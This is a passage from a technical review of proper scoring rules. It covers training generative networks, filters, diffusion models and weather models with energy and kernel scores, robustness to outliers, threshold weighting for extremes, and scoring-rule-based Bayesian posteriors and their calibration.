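For every θ, the fair score averaged over the noise equals the exact score S(P_θ, y). The distribution of the noise does not depend on θ, so under mild conditions the derivative of this average equals the average of the derivatives. The gradient from a few random samples is therefore correct on average. Stochastic gradient descent can use these noisy gradients because their errors tend to cancel over many small steps.

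A model with a single parameter θ shows this. Each sample is θ + ε, with ε standard normal, and the outcome is 1 above θ. The distance between two samples does not depend on θ, so only the first two terms contribute to the gradient. A sample below the outcome contributes −½ and a sample above it contributes ½. The two-sample gradient is therefore −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.708, 0.267 and 0.025. Its average is −0.683, which is also the derivative of the closed-form CRPS.

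Two samples are enough because a kernel score involves at most an expectation over pairs of draws. More samples make the gradient less noisy without changing its average. A single sample gives no information about the spread. With so few samples, the plug-in score would favour forecasts that are too narrow. Estimating the scaled CRPS from a few samples also introduces bias, because it contains a ratio and a logarithm of expectations.

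The chain rule doesn't give a useful gradient when outcomes are discrete. A network that predicts whether a species is present might compute a number and output its sign. A small change in θ usually doesn't change the sign, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shen and colleagues add random noise to the number before taking its sign. The probability of each sign then changes smoothly with θ, and they can estimate the gradient from values of the loss without differentiating the sign.

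### Generative networks and engression

Developers have typically trained generative networks adversarially, using a second network trained to distinguish generated samples from real data. This can be unstable and produce overconfident forecasts. Pacchiardi, Adewoyin and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, replaced the second network with a scoring rule that compares each forecast in a recorded series with the observation that followed. They proved that the resulting estimate is consistent even when successive observations depend on each other, whereas adversarial training assumes independence. On two simulated chaotic systems and a set of global weather observations, their method outperformed adversarial training, especially in calibration, and needed less tuning. According to Lang and colleagues, an energy score computed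 on patches of the map performed best among the multivariate scores in the weather experiments.

Engression, introduced by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, trains a network with the energy score, using two draws per case and fresh noise at every step. If the network can represent the true conditional distribution, the expected loss is minimised exactly when the network's samples follow that distribution for almost every x. Researchers have since used engression to emulate climate models and forecast epidemics.

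The 2026 generalisation by Shen and colleagues keeps the loss and adds a final step that turns the network's continuous output into a category, a rank or a yes-or-no answer. They tested it on the arctic plant data, holding out half of the 1,200 plots. It matched or outperformed specialised models of joint species occurrence, and it predicted the number of species on a plot with far better calibration than models fitted to one species at a time. Each fit took seconds on a graphics processor, compared with minutes to hours for the other joint models.

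A second application used a health survey of 27,983 people, with seven continuous measurements, five yes-or-no indicators and a self-rated health score for each. The generalised model predicted the joint distribution better than the alternatives on every split of the data, though it did slightly worse on the self-rated score. These comparisons change both the model and the loss, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the energy score.

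### Filters trained on simulated histories

A filter estimates the current state of a system from incomplete and noisy observations. Its target is the distribution of the state given all observations so far, which is usually impossible to compute. But a simulator can produce a true state and the observations that go with it. Given those observations, the true state is a draw from the target distribution. A strictly proper score therefore has its lowest expected value over simulated histories when the filter outputs the target distribution for almost every history.

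In *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026) trained neural filters this way, mostly on 8,192 simulated histories of 60 steps. They tried two network designs, each with two losses: the energy score with β = 1, and a normalised squared error of the ensemble mean. One design produces the updated ensemble directly, while the other learns corrections to the ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method that works best when the distribution is close to normal.

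In the simplest nonlinear test, the state is a point on a circle and the filter receives only a noisy measurement of its horizontal position. Points in the upper and lower halves of the circle can share the same horizontal position, so the target distribution has two peaks. The direct design, trained with the energy score on 30-member ensembles, reproduced both peaks when run with 10, 30 or 100 members. The same network trained with squared error did not, and neither did four conventional filters with up to 3,000 members.

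For a three-variable model of atmospheric convection, both designs came closer to the target distribution with the energy score than with squared error. The measure of closeness was itself an energy distance, which may have favoured them. In a larger test, with 40 variables of which the filter observed 10, Bach and colleagues also used the variogram score, which had played no part in training. There the benefit of the energy score depended on the observations and the design:

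- When the filter observed the variables themselves, the correction design performed about equally well with either loss and was among the best methods.
- When it observed only their squares, which hide the sign, the direct design trained with the energy score did best. The correction design did badly with either loss, probably because it could not represent several peaks.

The variogram score supported the same conclusions. In a linear problem with normal noise, where the Kalman filter gives the exact answer, the energy score also made training less sensitive to the optimisation step size.

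Bach and colleagues used the plug-in score, partly because the members of their filters interact and are not independent draws. At the ensemble sizes in their main experiments, the fair score worked about as well. But when they halved the ensemble in the circle problem to 15 members, training with the fair score brought no improvement, while the plug-in score still worked. In the convection model, both scores worked even with five members.

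### Regression with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a sample by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise, and standard training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Squared error corresponds to the energy score with β = 2, and Leban (2025) explains in *Energy-Tweedie* that this score determines only the mean. The mean is enough when the steps are very small, but regression models often work best with only 20 to 50 steps, and using the mean alone is then less reliable.

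Kneissl and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict a distribution for the noise and scored it with a strictly proper score. They tried separate normal distributions for each coordinate and mixtures of normals, both of which have a closed-form CRPS. They also tested a method by Valentin De Bortoli and colleagues, which draws samples of the noise and computes their energy score. In the table of results, the first row gives the average rank by CRPS among the four methods, and the other rows give the CRPS, on a different scale for each task.

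| Task | Squared error | Normal noise | Mixture of normals | Sampled energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard regression data sets, average rank | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Burgers' equation | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Surface temperature | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | not tested |

Predicting a distribution usually helped, but the sampled energy score was rarely the best way to do it. It did worse than squared error on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic system. De Bortoli and colleagues also reported that training with samples took 1.3 to 7 times as long as standard training. When a closed form is available and flexible enough, it can avoid both the extra training time and the sampling noise.

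Models with a lower CRPS did not always have better intervals. In the temperature test, the mixture model's 95% intervals contained only 83% of the outcomes, compared with 97% for the model trained with squared error. Kneissl and colleagues ran this test only once because of the resources it required. They also tried a joint normal distribution for the noise, which gave a CRPS of 0.38 and intervals that contained 94% of the outcomes. The best noise distribution depended on the task. The joint normal version had the best average rank in estimating depth from single photographs, but the worst or joint-worst CRPS on the two equations.

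### Machine-learned weather models

A weather model has to predict whole maps, so one might expect the energy score to train it better than the CRPS, which ignores dependence between places. Lang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a version of AIFS-CRPS, a global weather model, on a grid of about one degree. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2020 and evaluated eight-member ensembles for 2022. Apart from the loss, the three models had the same design and training:

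- The first used the almost fair CRPS at each grid point.
- The second used the fair energy score for the whole map of each variable.
- The third used the fair energy score for small neighbourhoods, built by linking each grid point to its 16 nearest neighbours, plus 0.1 times the energy score for the whole map.

The small whole-map term makes the third loss strictly proper.

Skill did not differ noticeably outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version appeared to do best and the whole-map energy score somewhat worse than the other two. Evaluating the forecasts with energy scores instead of the CRPS led to the same conclusions.

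The first model's good results suggest that its network provides much of the dependence between places by itself. The network computes all the values on a map together, from shared inputs. Another weather model, FGN, uses the same random noise vector at every location to encourage coherent maps.

Lang and colleagues then trained a smaller model with twelve different losses and measured how much variation its forecasts contained at each spatial scale. Both the ordinary CRPS and the whole-map energy score controlled small-scale variation poorly, and the energy score had no apparent advantage. One likely reason is that the distance between two maps sums squared differences over all scales, so fine detail with little variance hardly affects it.

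Scoring the scales separately made the forecasts more realistic. In one method, the researchers smoothed the maps over distances of about 100, 200, 400 and 800 kilometres and scored the differences between successive versions. In another, they split each map into waves and added a score for each wave's size, or for its size and position. The wave-based losses at first controlled fine detail less well than the smoothing-based ones, but gave very similar results once the researchers weighted the wavelengths. The weights mattered at least as much as the method of separating the scales, and the choice of multivariate score had a smaller effect.

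The models were small and trained briefly on a coarse grid. Larger models and longer training might reduce the differences between losses. Finer grids could change the conclusions, because coherent detail is harder to maintain at high resolution.

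## How one outlying outcome affects a score and a ranking

An average score includes every past outcome, even one that a faulty instrument or a typing error produced. A single such value can raise the average considerably and may determine which forecaster ranks first. Its effect depends largely on how fast the score grows as the outcome moves away from the forecast.

### The sensitivity index

Bolin and Wallin, in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score robust if the penalty for any forecast stays bounded however far away the outcome y lies. If the penalty grows in proportion to ‖y‖^α, α is the score's sensitivity for that forecast. The sensitivity index is the largest α over all the forecasts under consideration. This definition of robustness applies only to the score, not to whether a Bayesian posterior built from the score resists outliers.

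For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithmic score is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ + ½ log 2π,

so its sensitivity is 2. A Laplace forecast, whose density falls off like exp(−|y − μ|/b), gives |y − μ|/b + log 2b, which grows only linearly. A density proportional to exp(−y⁴) would give a sensitivity of 4. The logarithmic score therefore has no single index for all forecasts, because its growth depends on the tails the forecaster chose.

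The energy score depends on the outcome only through E‖X − y‖^β. The lengths of X − y and y differ by at most ‖X‖, so the ratio of E‖X − y‖^β to ‖y‖^β approaches 1 as the outcome moves farther away. The index is therefore β for every forecast with a finite β-th moment. If the kernel never exceeds some number M, neither does E h(X, y), and the index is 0. The scaled CRPS has index 1, like the CRPS, because dividing by the forecast's spread changes the slope but the growth stays linear.

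To illustrate the difference, the table gives the plug-in scores of the three-member ensemble (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) as the outcome moves away from it. The table also gives the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and covariance matrix.

| Outcome | Logarithmic, fitted normal | Energy, β = 1 | Energy, β = ½ | Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
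| (3,3) | 13.8 | 2.76 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| (10,10) | 198 | 12.5 | 3.14 | 0.70 |
| (100,100) | 22,203 | 140 | 11.4 | 0.70 |

The Gaussian kernel score cannot exceed 0.70, which is 1 minus half the ensemble's spread. If 99 outcomes fall at (1,1) and one at (10,10), the outlier raises the average energy score with β = 1 by 18%, but the average Gaussian kernel score by only 1%.

### From scores to rankings

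A ranking depends on the difference between two forecasters' scores for the same outcomes, which can stay bounded even if both scores grow without limit. If X and Z are draws from the two forecasts, the triangle inequality ensures that ‖X − y‖ and ‖Z − y‖ differ by at most ‖X − Z‖. With β = 1, the forecasts' average distances to the outcome therefore differ by at most E‖X − Z‖, wherever the outcome lies. The sensitivity index does not reflect this bound. The logarithmic score has no such bound, because for two normal forecasts with different standard deviations the difference in scores grows with the square of the distance to the outcome.

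Bolin and Wallin illustrate the effect on rankings with two models and two quantities. The narrow model states a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 for Y₁, and one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8 for Y₂. The wide model has means of 0 and 4.9 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.85. The outcomes are 0 for Y₁ and 0.5 for Y₂, so both models miss Y₂ by more than five standard deviations. With lower scores better, the results are:

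| Score and model | Y₁ | Y₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, narrow | 0.002 | 4.049 | 2.025 |
| CRPS, wide | 0.023 | 3.920 | 1.972 |
| Logarithmic, narrow | −3.69 | 16.5 | 6.42 |
| Logarithmic, wide | −1.38 | 14.15 | 6.38 |
| Scaled CRPS, narrow | −1.53 | 4.93 | 1.70 |
| Scaled CRPS, wide | −0.38 | 4.57 | 2.09 |

The narrow model forecasts Y₁ much better, and both models forecast Y₂ about equally badly. Yet the CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the wide model higher, because its small advantage on Y₂ outweighs the narrow model's advantage on Y₁. Under the CRPS, the wide model's advantage on Y₂ is 0.128, of which 0.100 comes from the difference in means and 0.028 from the difference in spread. It would still be 0.128 if Y₂ had been −5, whereas the advantage under the logarithmic score would rise from 2.4 to 10.2.

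The scaled CRPS picks the narrow model because it measures errors in Y₁ relative to the small spread of the forecasts. Robustness does not explain the choice, since the scaled CRPS also has an index of 1. The example therefore combines an outlier with the scale dependence of the CRPS.

### The robust CRPS

To make the CRPS robust, Bolin and Wallin replace the distance |x − y| with min(|x − y|, c), so that errors beyond the cut-off c add no further penalty. The score remains proper because the capped distance equals c minus the length of the overlap between two intervals of length c, one centred at x and the other at y. For any weights aᵢ and points xᵢ, the double sum of aᵢaⱼ times the overlap between the intervals centred at xᵢ and xⱼ is the integral of a square, so it is never negative. If the weights add to zero, the constant c cancels, and the same double sum with capped distances in place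 of overlaps is never positive.

This argument applies only to a single quantity. With two or more, capping the Euclidean distance in the same way does not give a conditionally negative definite kernel, so the resulting score can be improper. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem, as does the inverse multiquadric kernel, 1 − (1 + ‖x − y‖²)^(−1/2), which approaches its upper limit more slowly.

In the two-model example, the robust CRPS with c = 1 reverses the ranking, giving the narrow model an average of 0.334 and the wide one 0.340. With c = 2, both averages round to 0.784, and the wide model is still very slightly ahead, almost entirely because of its greater spread. When an outcome is far from both forecasts, their capped distances to it are equal, but the score subtracts more for the wider forecast, so the cap limits that forecast's advantage without removing it.

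The cut-off is an absolute distance, so it works poorly when some outcomes are much more predictable than others. With c = 2 again, at a site where the true standard deviation is 0.1, a reading 10 standard deviations away is only 1 unit off and receives the full penalty. At a site with a standard deviation of 5, more than three quarters of pairs of draws from a correct forecast are over 2 units apart, and the cap hides much of the difference between good and bad forecasts.

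Making c proportional to the true standard deviation would solve this, but nobody knows that value. Using the forecaster's stated standard deviation instead would let her control the kernel. Bolin and Wallin suggest basing c on a reference forecast, though they consider this problematic too. They know of no proper score that protects against outliers on a relative scale.

The researchers also tested the capped scores on 100 simulated observations from a random surface with variance 1. Each model predicted every observation from the other 99, and the researchers counted how often the correct model had a better average score than one with the wrong correlation range. Without outliers, capping at c = 2 made little difference. They then added a normal error with standard deviation 5 to one randomly chosen observation. The wrong model then ranked first more often under every score, but the increase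 was smaller with the capped scores. Capping could not remove all of the outlier's effect, because the models also used the faulty value to predict its neighbours.

Even under a robust score, forecasters have some incentive to predict erroneous readings. If a fraction ε of the readings are errors with distribution R, and the rest follow Q, the best forecast of the readings is the mixture (1 − ε)Q + εR. Under a kernel score, the expected score for forecasting Q is worse than that for the mixture by only ε²d(R, Q). Suppose Q is standard normal and 1% of the readings are errors centred at 100 with standard deviation 1. The expected score for forecasting Q is then worse by about 50 under the logarithmic score, 0.01 under the CRPS and 0.00006 under the Gaussian kernel score with γ = 1. The incentive to predict the errors is therefore small under the CRPS and smaller still under a bounded score.

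### When the outlier is a real event

The case for robustness is weaker if the distant value really occurred. Suppose the outcome is (10,10) and a second forecaster has the same three-member ensemble shifted by 5 in both coordinates. Her energy score is 5.5, compared with 12.5 for the original forecaster, who was much further off. The Gaussian kernel score with γ = 1 is 0.70 for both. If the quantities were water levels, a forecaster who expected a serious flood would get the same kernel score as one who expected hardly any rise.

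A larger bandwidth would separate them, but it would also make the score less sensitive to errors in spread and dependence. The score depends only on the forecast and the recorded number, so at any bandwidth it is the same whether that number came from a broken gauge or a real flood.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred, because extremes matter most, leaves false alarms unpenalized. If a flood has a 5% chance and only flood days count, a forecaster gets the best score by predicting a flood with certainty every day.

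The same happens with any proper score. Multiply the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, and suppose that outcomes come from Q with density q. Then

E[w(Y)S(P, Y)] = E[w(Y)] · S(P, Q_w),

where Q_w has a density proportional to w(y)q(y). The forecaster cannot influence E[w(Y)], so she does best to state Q_w instead of Q. If w is 1 on extreme days and 0 otherwise, Q_w is the distribution of outcomes given that an extreme occurs. The weighted score is therefore improper.

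Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. They drew each outcome from a normal distribution with variance ⅔ and a mean that varied from case to case, so that the outcomes as a whole were standard normal. The perfect forecaster knew the mean in each case, and the unconditional forecaster always stated a standard normal distribution. The "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast up by 2.5. Outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%, counted as extreme.

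| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, extreme cases only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist's forecast is by far the worst overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most extremes. The reversal is most serious where even the best forecast leaves much uncertainty, as with earthquakes or financial crises.

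The choice of which cases to score also affects comparisons of weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared single-valued forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in 2022 from three AI models and one physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do best when they counted only observed records, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that covered all cases. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their penalty came from misses, while most of the physics-based model's came from false alarms. One of the weighted scores, a version of the squared error, is also biased against false alarms, which it penalises three times as heavily as misses when forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold.

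### Threshold-weighted kernel scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the simulation table avoids the dilemma by placing the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

∫ w(t)(F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

The threshold-weighted CRPS uses every forecast case, and it remains proper because it is a weighted sum of Brier scores. In *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel show that it is also a kernel score, with kernel |v(x) − v(y)|. The "chaining function" v has slope w, the weight given to each threshold. If only thresholds above τ matter, v(x) = max(x, τ), which moves every value below τ up to τ.

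For example, suppose that only rainfall above 50 millimetres matters and an ensemble has members at 20, 40 and 80. The chaining function raises every value below 50 to 50, so the members become 50, 50 and 80. If 70 millimetres fall, the plug-in score is 10. If only 10 fall, the outcome also becomes 50 and the score is 3.3, a penalty for the false alarm. A forecaster whose members are all below 50 would score 20 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first ensemble has the lower, and so better, average score if 70 millimetres fall more than a quarter of the time and 10 fall otherwise.

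The same construction works for several quantities and any conditionally negative definite kernel. The threshold-weighted kernel score is

E h(v(X), v(y)) − ½E h(v(X), v(X′)),

and h(x, y) = ‖x − y‖^β gives a threshold-weighted energy score. Like other scores that transform the forecast and the outcome alike, it remains proper as long as v does not depend on the forecast. Users who care only about a certain region can map everything outside it to a single point and leave everything inside it unchanged. If the original score is strictly proper, two forecasts then tie only if they give the same probabilities to all events inside the region.

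When a forecast covers several quantities, the same region allows several choices of v, and the choice can change the ranking. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel scored three-day rainfall forecasts at 245 stations in and around Switzerland for the autumns of 2018 and 2019. They compared a 21-member ensemble with versions that statistically corrected each day's distribution and then combined the days in different ways. The table shows three of the forecasts. The weighted scores map all outcomes outside the region to one point.

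| Forecast | Energy score | Weighted: at least 25 mm on every day | Weighted: at least 75 mm in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 3.33 | 0.102 | 0.674 |
| Corrected, days independent | 3.27 | 0.114 | 0.601 |
| Corrected, days fully dependent | 3.35 | 0.107 | 0.602 |

The original ensemble scored best for three wet days in a row but worst for a high total. When the researchers raised every daily value below 25 millimetres to 25, the original ensemble had the worst score of the three ensembles for successive wet days, at 0.733 compared with 0.681 and 0.686. That version of the score also counts heavy rain on a single day. The ranking for three wet days in a row is uncertain because each of those average scores has a standard error of about 0.011, as large as most of the differences between them.

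Weighting is useful mainly because it makes a score emphasise the errors the user cares about. It does not necessarily make a comparison more powerful. If one forecast is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses the likelihood of all the data, and weighted scores brought little or no benefit in simulations by Lerch and colleagues. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel compared two forecasts, one better in the upper tail and the other in the lower. The unweighted scores could not distinguish between them, but the threshold-weighted energy score increasingly favoured the forecast with the better upper tail as the threshold rose.

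When the interval of interest has both a lower and an upper limit, the threshold-weighted CRPS still depends on how the forecast divides the probability outside it between the two sides. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence by merging all outcomes outside the interval before applying the score. The method also handles gradually changing weights and forecasts of several quantities at once.

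No kernel score can reliably verify a forecast's far tail. If Q is true and a forecaster states (1 − ε)Q + εR, where R has much heavier tails, her excess is again ε²d(R, Q). With ε = 0.001, this is a millionth of her excess for stating R alone, yet R may supply nearly all the probability she gives to the most extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a similar negative result for proper scores in general. Threshold weighting does not remove this limitation, because the weighted score is also a kernel score.

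### Deciding whether a value is an error or a signal

Threshold weighting makes an energy score less robust to outliers. The weighted score has no upper limit, and ordinary days contribute little to it, so one false reading above the threshold can dominate the average. Before choosing a score, the user therefore has to decide whether an outlying value is an error or a value that the quantity being forecast really took.

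Neither the size of the value nor a bad score can settle this, because even ordinary outcomes look surprising to an overconfident forecaster. The decision should rest on evidence that does not come from the forecasts:

1. Before computing any scores, decide which checks a suspicious value must pass. They might include physical limits, the instrument's maintenance record, and readings from nearby stations or a second data source.
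2. If the evidence shows an error, correct the value or drop that occasion for every forecaster.
3. If the value is real, keep it and use a score that registers how far each forecast missed. If extremes matter most, add a threshold-weighted score.
4. If the evidence is inconclusive, compute the ranking with and without the value, and also under a bounded score. If the rankings disagree, report that the result depends on one doubtful value.

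If a rain gauge records 300 millimetres in a day while all its neighbours record less than 10, the reading is probably an error, though a very local storm is possible. If the neighbours record between 180 and 250, the 300-millimetre reading is probably real, and dropping it would reward forecasters who missed the storm.

Cut-offs, bandwidths and thresholds also need to be set in advance. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, took their thresholds for extreme and record heat from the climate of 1979–2017 and scored forecasts for 2022. They also repeated the comparison with station observations, which guards against conclusions that depend on one data source. The AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based one with both data sources.

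Removing erroneous readings can still distort a comparison if instruments fail more often in extreme conditions. If gauges tend to break in storms, dropping their faulty readings leaves too high a proportion of calm days, and forecasters who underestimate storms look better than they are. In that case, it is better to fill the gaps from a second source, such as radar, than to drop those days.

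## Turning a score into a posterior and sampling from it

Fitting a model by minimising a score gives one set of parameter values and no measure of their uncertainty. Bayesian statisticians express that uncertainty as a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior. They multiply a prior π(θ), which represents their beliefs before seeing the data, by the likelihood p(y|θ), and rescale the product so that it totals 1. The likelihood is the probability or density that the model with parameters θ gives to the outcome y. Many simulators have no computable likelihood, but a score can take its place.

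### The generalised Bayes update

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, considered data that bear on a parameter only through a loss ℓ(θ, y). If θ is a median, for example, the loss can be |θ − y|. They argue that the posterior should be proportional to

π(θ) exp{−ℓ(θ, y)}.

Their argument treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. A good posterior ν puts its probability on parameter values with a low loss, but it should not stray from the prior without reason. They therefore minimise

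∫ ℓ(θ, y) ν(dθ) + KL(ν, π),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This sum equals the divergence between ν and the distribution proportional to π(θ) exp{−ℓ(θ, y)}, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two distributions are the same.

Bissiri and colleagues choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence because they require coherence, meaning that updating on two observations together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. They show that, within a broad family of divergences, only this one meets the requirement.

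With the loss −log p(y|θ), the formula is Bayes' theorem. Bissiri and colleagues insist that with any other loss, the result expresses beliefs about a different target, the parameter value with the lowest expected loss, and is not an approximation to the ordinary posterior.

### The scoring-rule posterior

If the loss is a score, n observations give the scoring-rule posterior

π(θ) exp{−w Σᵢ S(P_θ, yᵢ)}, normalised.

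The learning rate w sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. The logarithmic score with w = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Other scores have no natural value of w. An energy score for wind, for example, is in metres per second, and w has to convert it to a pure number.

Suppose that two models give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that each model has prior probability ½, and that the event happens on 8 of 10 occasions. Ordinary Bayes gives the second model a posterior probability of 0.87. With the Brier score, the second model's total penalty is lower by 8 × 0.21 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.90, so its posterior probability is 0.71 with w = 1 and 0.86 with w = 2. The order of the occasions makes no difference because the penalties are added.

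*MMD-Bayes* (Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier, 2019) proposed a posterior proportional to π(θ) exp{−b MMD²(P_θ, P̂)}, where P̂ puts probability 1/n on each of the n observations and b is a positive constant. The squared MMD is twice the excess kernel score, so it equals (2/n) Σᵢ S(P_θ, yᵢ) plus a term that does not depend on θ. The MMD-Bayes posterior is therefore the scoring-rule posterior for a kernel score, with w = 2b/n. *Generalized Bayesian likelihood-free inference* (Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta, 2024) gives w = b/n because its kernel score is twice S.

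### Where the posterior concentrates

As n grows, the average score approaches the expected score, and differences between parameter values in the exponent grow in proportion to n. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022) prove in *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference Using Scoring Rules Estimators* that the posterior concentrates on the parameter value θ* with the lowest expected score. The main conditions are that θ* is unique, that the expected score curves upwards in every direction there, that the score is smooth in θ, and that the prior density is positive and continuous at θ*. θ* is the true parameter value if the model is right, its parameters are identifiable and the score is strictly proper.

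For a bounded kernel, Pacchiardi and Dutta also show that, with high probability, the posterior average of the squared MMD from the true distribution is within order 1/√n of the smallest value the model can reach. This guarantee holds for finite samples and requires neither a correct model nor a unique minimiser. Their version for the energy score requires bounded outcomes.

The bound of Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier shrinks faster but is looser when the model is wrong. Averaged over data sets, their posterior mean of the squared MMD is at most 16/n plus 8 times the smallest possible value. The bound requires the prior to give probability at least exp(−w/2) to parameter values within an MMD of 1/√n of the best one. In a smooth model with p parameters, the prior probability of that region usually shrinks like n^(−p/2), so w would have to grow roughly like p log n. A fixed w eventually violates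 this condition, although the posterior still concentrates under the first theorem's conditions.

### Why credible intervals can have the wrong coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Many users also expect such intervals to contain θ* in about 95% of repeated data sets, a property called frequentist coverage. In large samples, ordinary Bayes achieves this when the model is correct, but the scoring-rule posterior generally does not, even with a correct model and a strictly proper score.

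Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected score at θ*, and let J be the covariance matrix of the gradient of S(P_θ, Y) there. For large n, the posterior is approximately normal around the minimum-score estimate, with covariance matrix

(wH)⁻¹/n.

From one data set to another, however, the estimate itself varies with covariance matrix

H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n,

known as the sandwich covariance. The two agree only if J = H/w. For the logarithmic score and a correct model, J = H, so w = 1 is right. For other scores, J need not even be proportional to H, and then no single w corrects every interval.

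The CRPS shows how large the error can be. Suppose the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, and we treat both the mean and the standard deviation as unknown. For the mean, H = 1/√π = 0.564 and J = ⅓, so the right learning rate is H/J = 1.69. For the standard deviation, H = 0.282 and J = 0.049, so the right rate is 5.73. The table gives the large-sample coverage of 95% intervals.

| Learning rate w | Coverage for the mean | Coverage for the standard deviation |
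|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.69 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| 5.73 | 71% | 95% |

The first and third rows also show the effect of the score convention. Setting w = 1 with the doubled energy score gives the same posterior as setting w = 2 with the score used here. Doubling the score while keeping w = 1 turns intervals for the mean that are too wide into intervals that are too narrow.

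One remedy corrects the whole covariance matrix instead of a single number. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, Giummolè and co-authors fixed w at 1 and adjusted the parameter so that the posterior's large-sample covariance matched that of the minimum-score estimate.

### Units and coordinates

Rescaling the data also changes the right learning rate. If every outcome is multiplied by a, the energy score is multiplied by a^β, and w must be divided by a^β to leave the posterior unchanged. Suppose the outcomes in the example above are wind speeds in metres per second and w = 1.69. Converting the data to knots without changing w lowers the coverage for the mean from 95% to 84%. With the Gaussian kernel score, w can stay the same if the bandwidth is rescaled with the data.

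Adjusting w cannot undo the effects of nonlinear changes of coordinates, such as taking logarithms of rainfall. If the model is right and the score strictly proper, the posterior still concentrates on the true parameter value, but the transformation can alter its width and shape. If the model is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on a different value, because an error of 10 millimetres counts differently on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary Bayes avoids this problem because a one-to-one change of coordinates adds a term to the logarithmic score that does not depend on θ, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised.

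Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this dependence reasonable because the user has chosen to minimise a score in particular coordinates. The user should therefore choose the coordinates along with the score, before seeing the posterior.

### Matching the strength of evidence

Pacchiardi and Dutta proposed a quick rule for setting w that compares the posterior with a reference posterior. It uses the Bayes factor, the number by which an observation multiplies the odds of θ against another value θ′. For a scoring-rule posterior,

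log BF(θ, θ′; y) = −w[S(P_θ, y) − S(P_θ′, y)].

If the reference posterior has Bayes factor BF_ref, the two agree for this pair when

w = −log BF_ref(θ, θ′; y) / [S(P_θ, y) − S(P_θ′, y)].

Different pairs give different values of w, so the rule is to draw many pairs from the prior and take the median of those values. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, matching the Brier score to ordinary Bayes gives w = 2.24 if the event happens and 2.35 if it doesn't.

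The reference can be another scoring-rule posterior. In a test with one observed quantity, Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta set w = 1 for the energy score, and the rule gave w = 28.1 for the Gaussian kernel score. With five quantities, it gave w = 191. All these rates would be twice as large under the convention used here.

The rule takes little computation because it requires only simulations from the prior and the model. But it uses neither H nor J, so it is not designed to give correct coverage. It makes the new posterior similar in width to the reference posterior, so if the reference is too narrow, the new one probably will be too.

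### Calibrating the learning rate for coverage

Other methods choose w by estimating coverage directly. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) uses a bootstrap procedure:

1. Find the parameter value θ̂ that minimises the total loss on the observed data.
2. Draw B new data sets by sampling the observations with replacement.
3. With the current w, form a credible region from each new data set.
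4. Count how often the region contains θ̂, which stands in for the unknown θ*.
5. Raise w if the coverage is above the target and lower it if the coverage is below, then repeat.

A hundred data sets and ten rounds would require a thousand posteriors. Pacchiardi and Dutta considered most such methods too computationally demanding or unusable for simulators, because they need repeated posteriors, derivatives of the loss or the minimiser itself. When sampling is slow, the 2026 procedure reduces computation by reweighting the draws from one posterior to represent another. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) replaces the resampled data sets with continuous random weights on the original observations.

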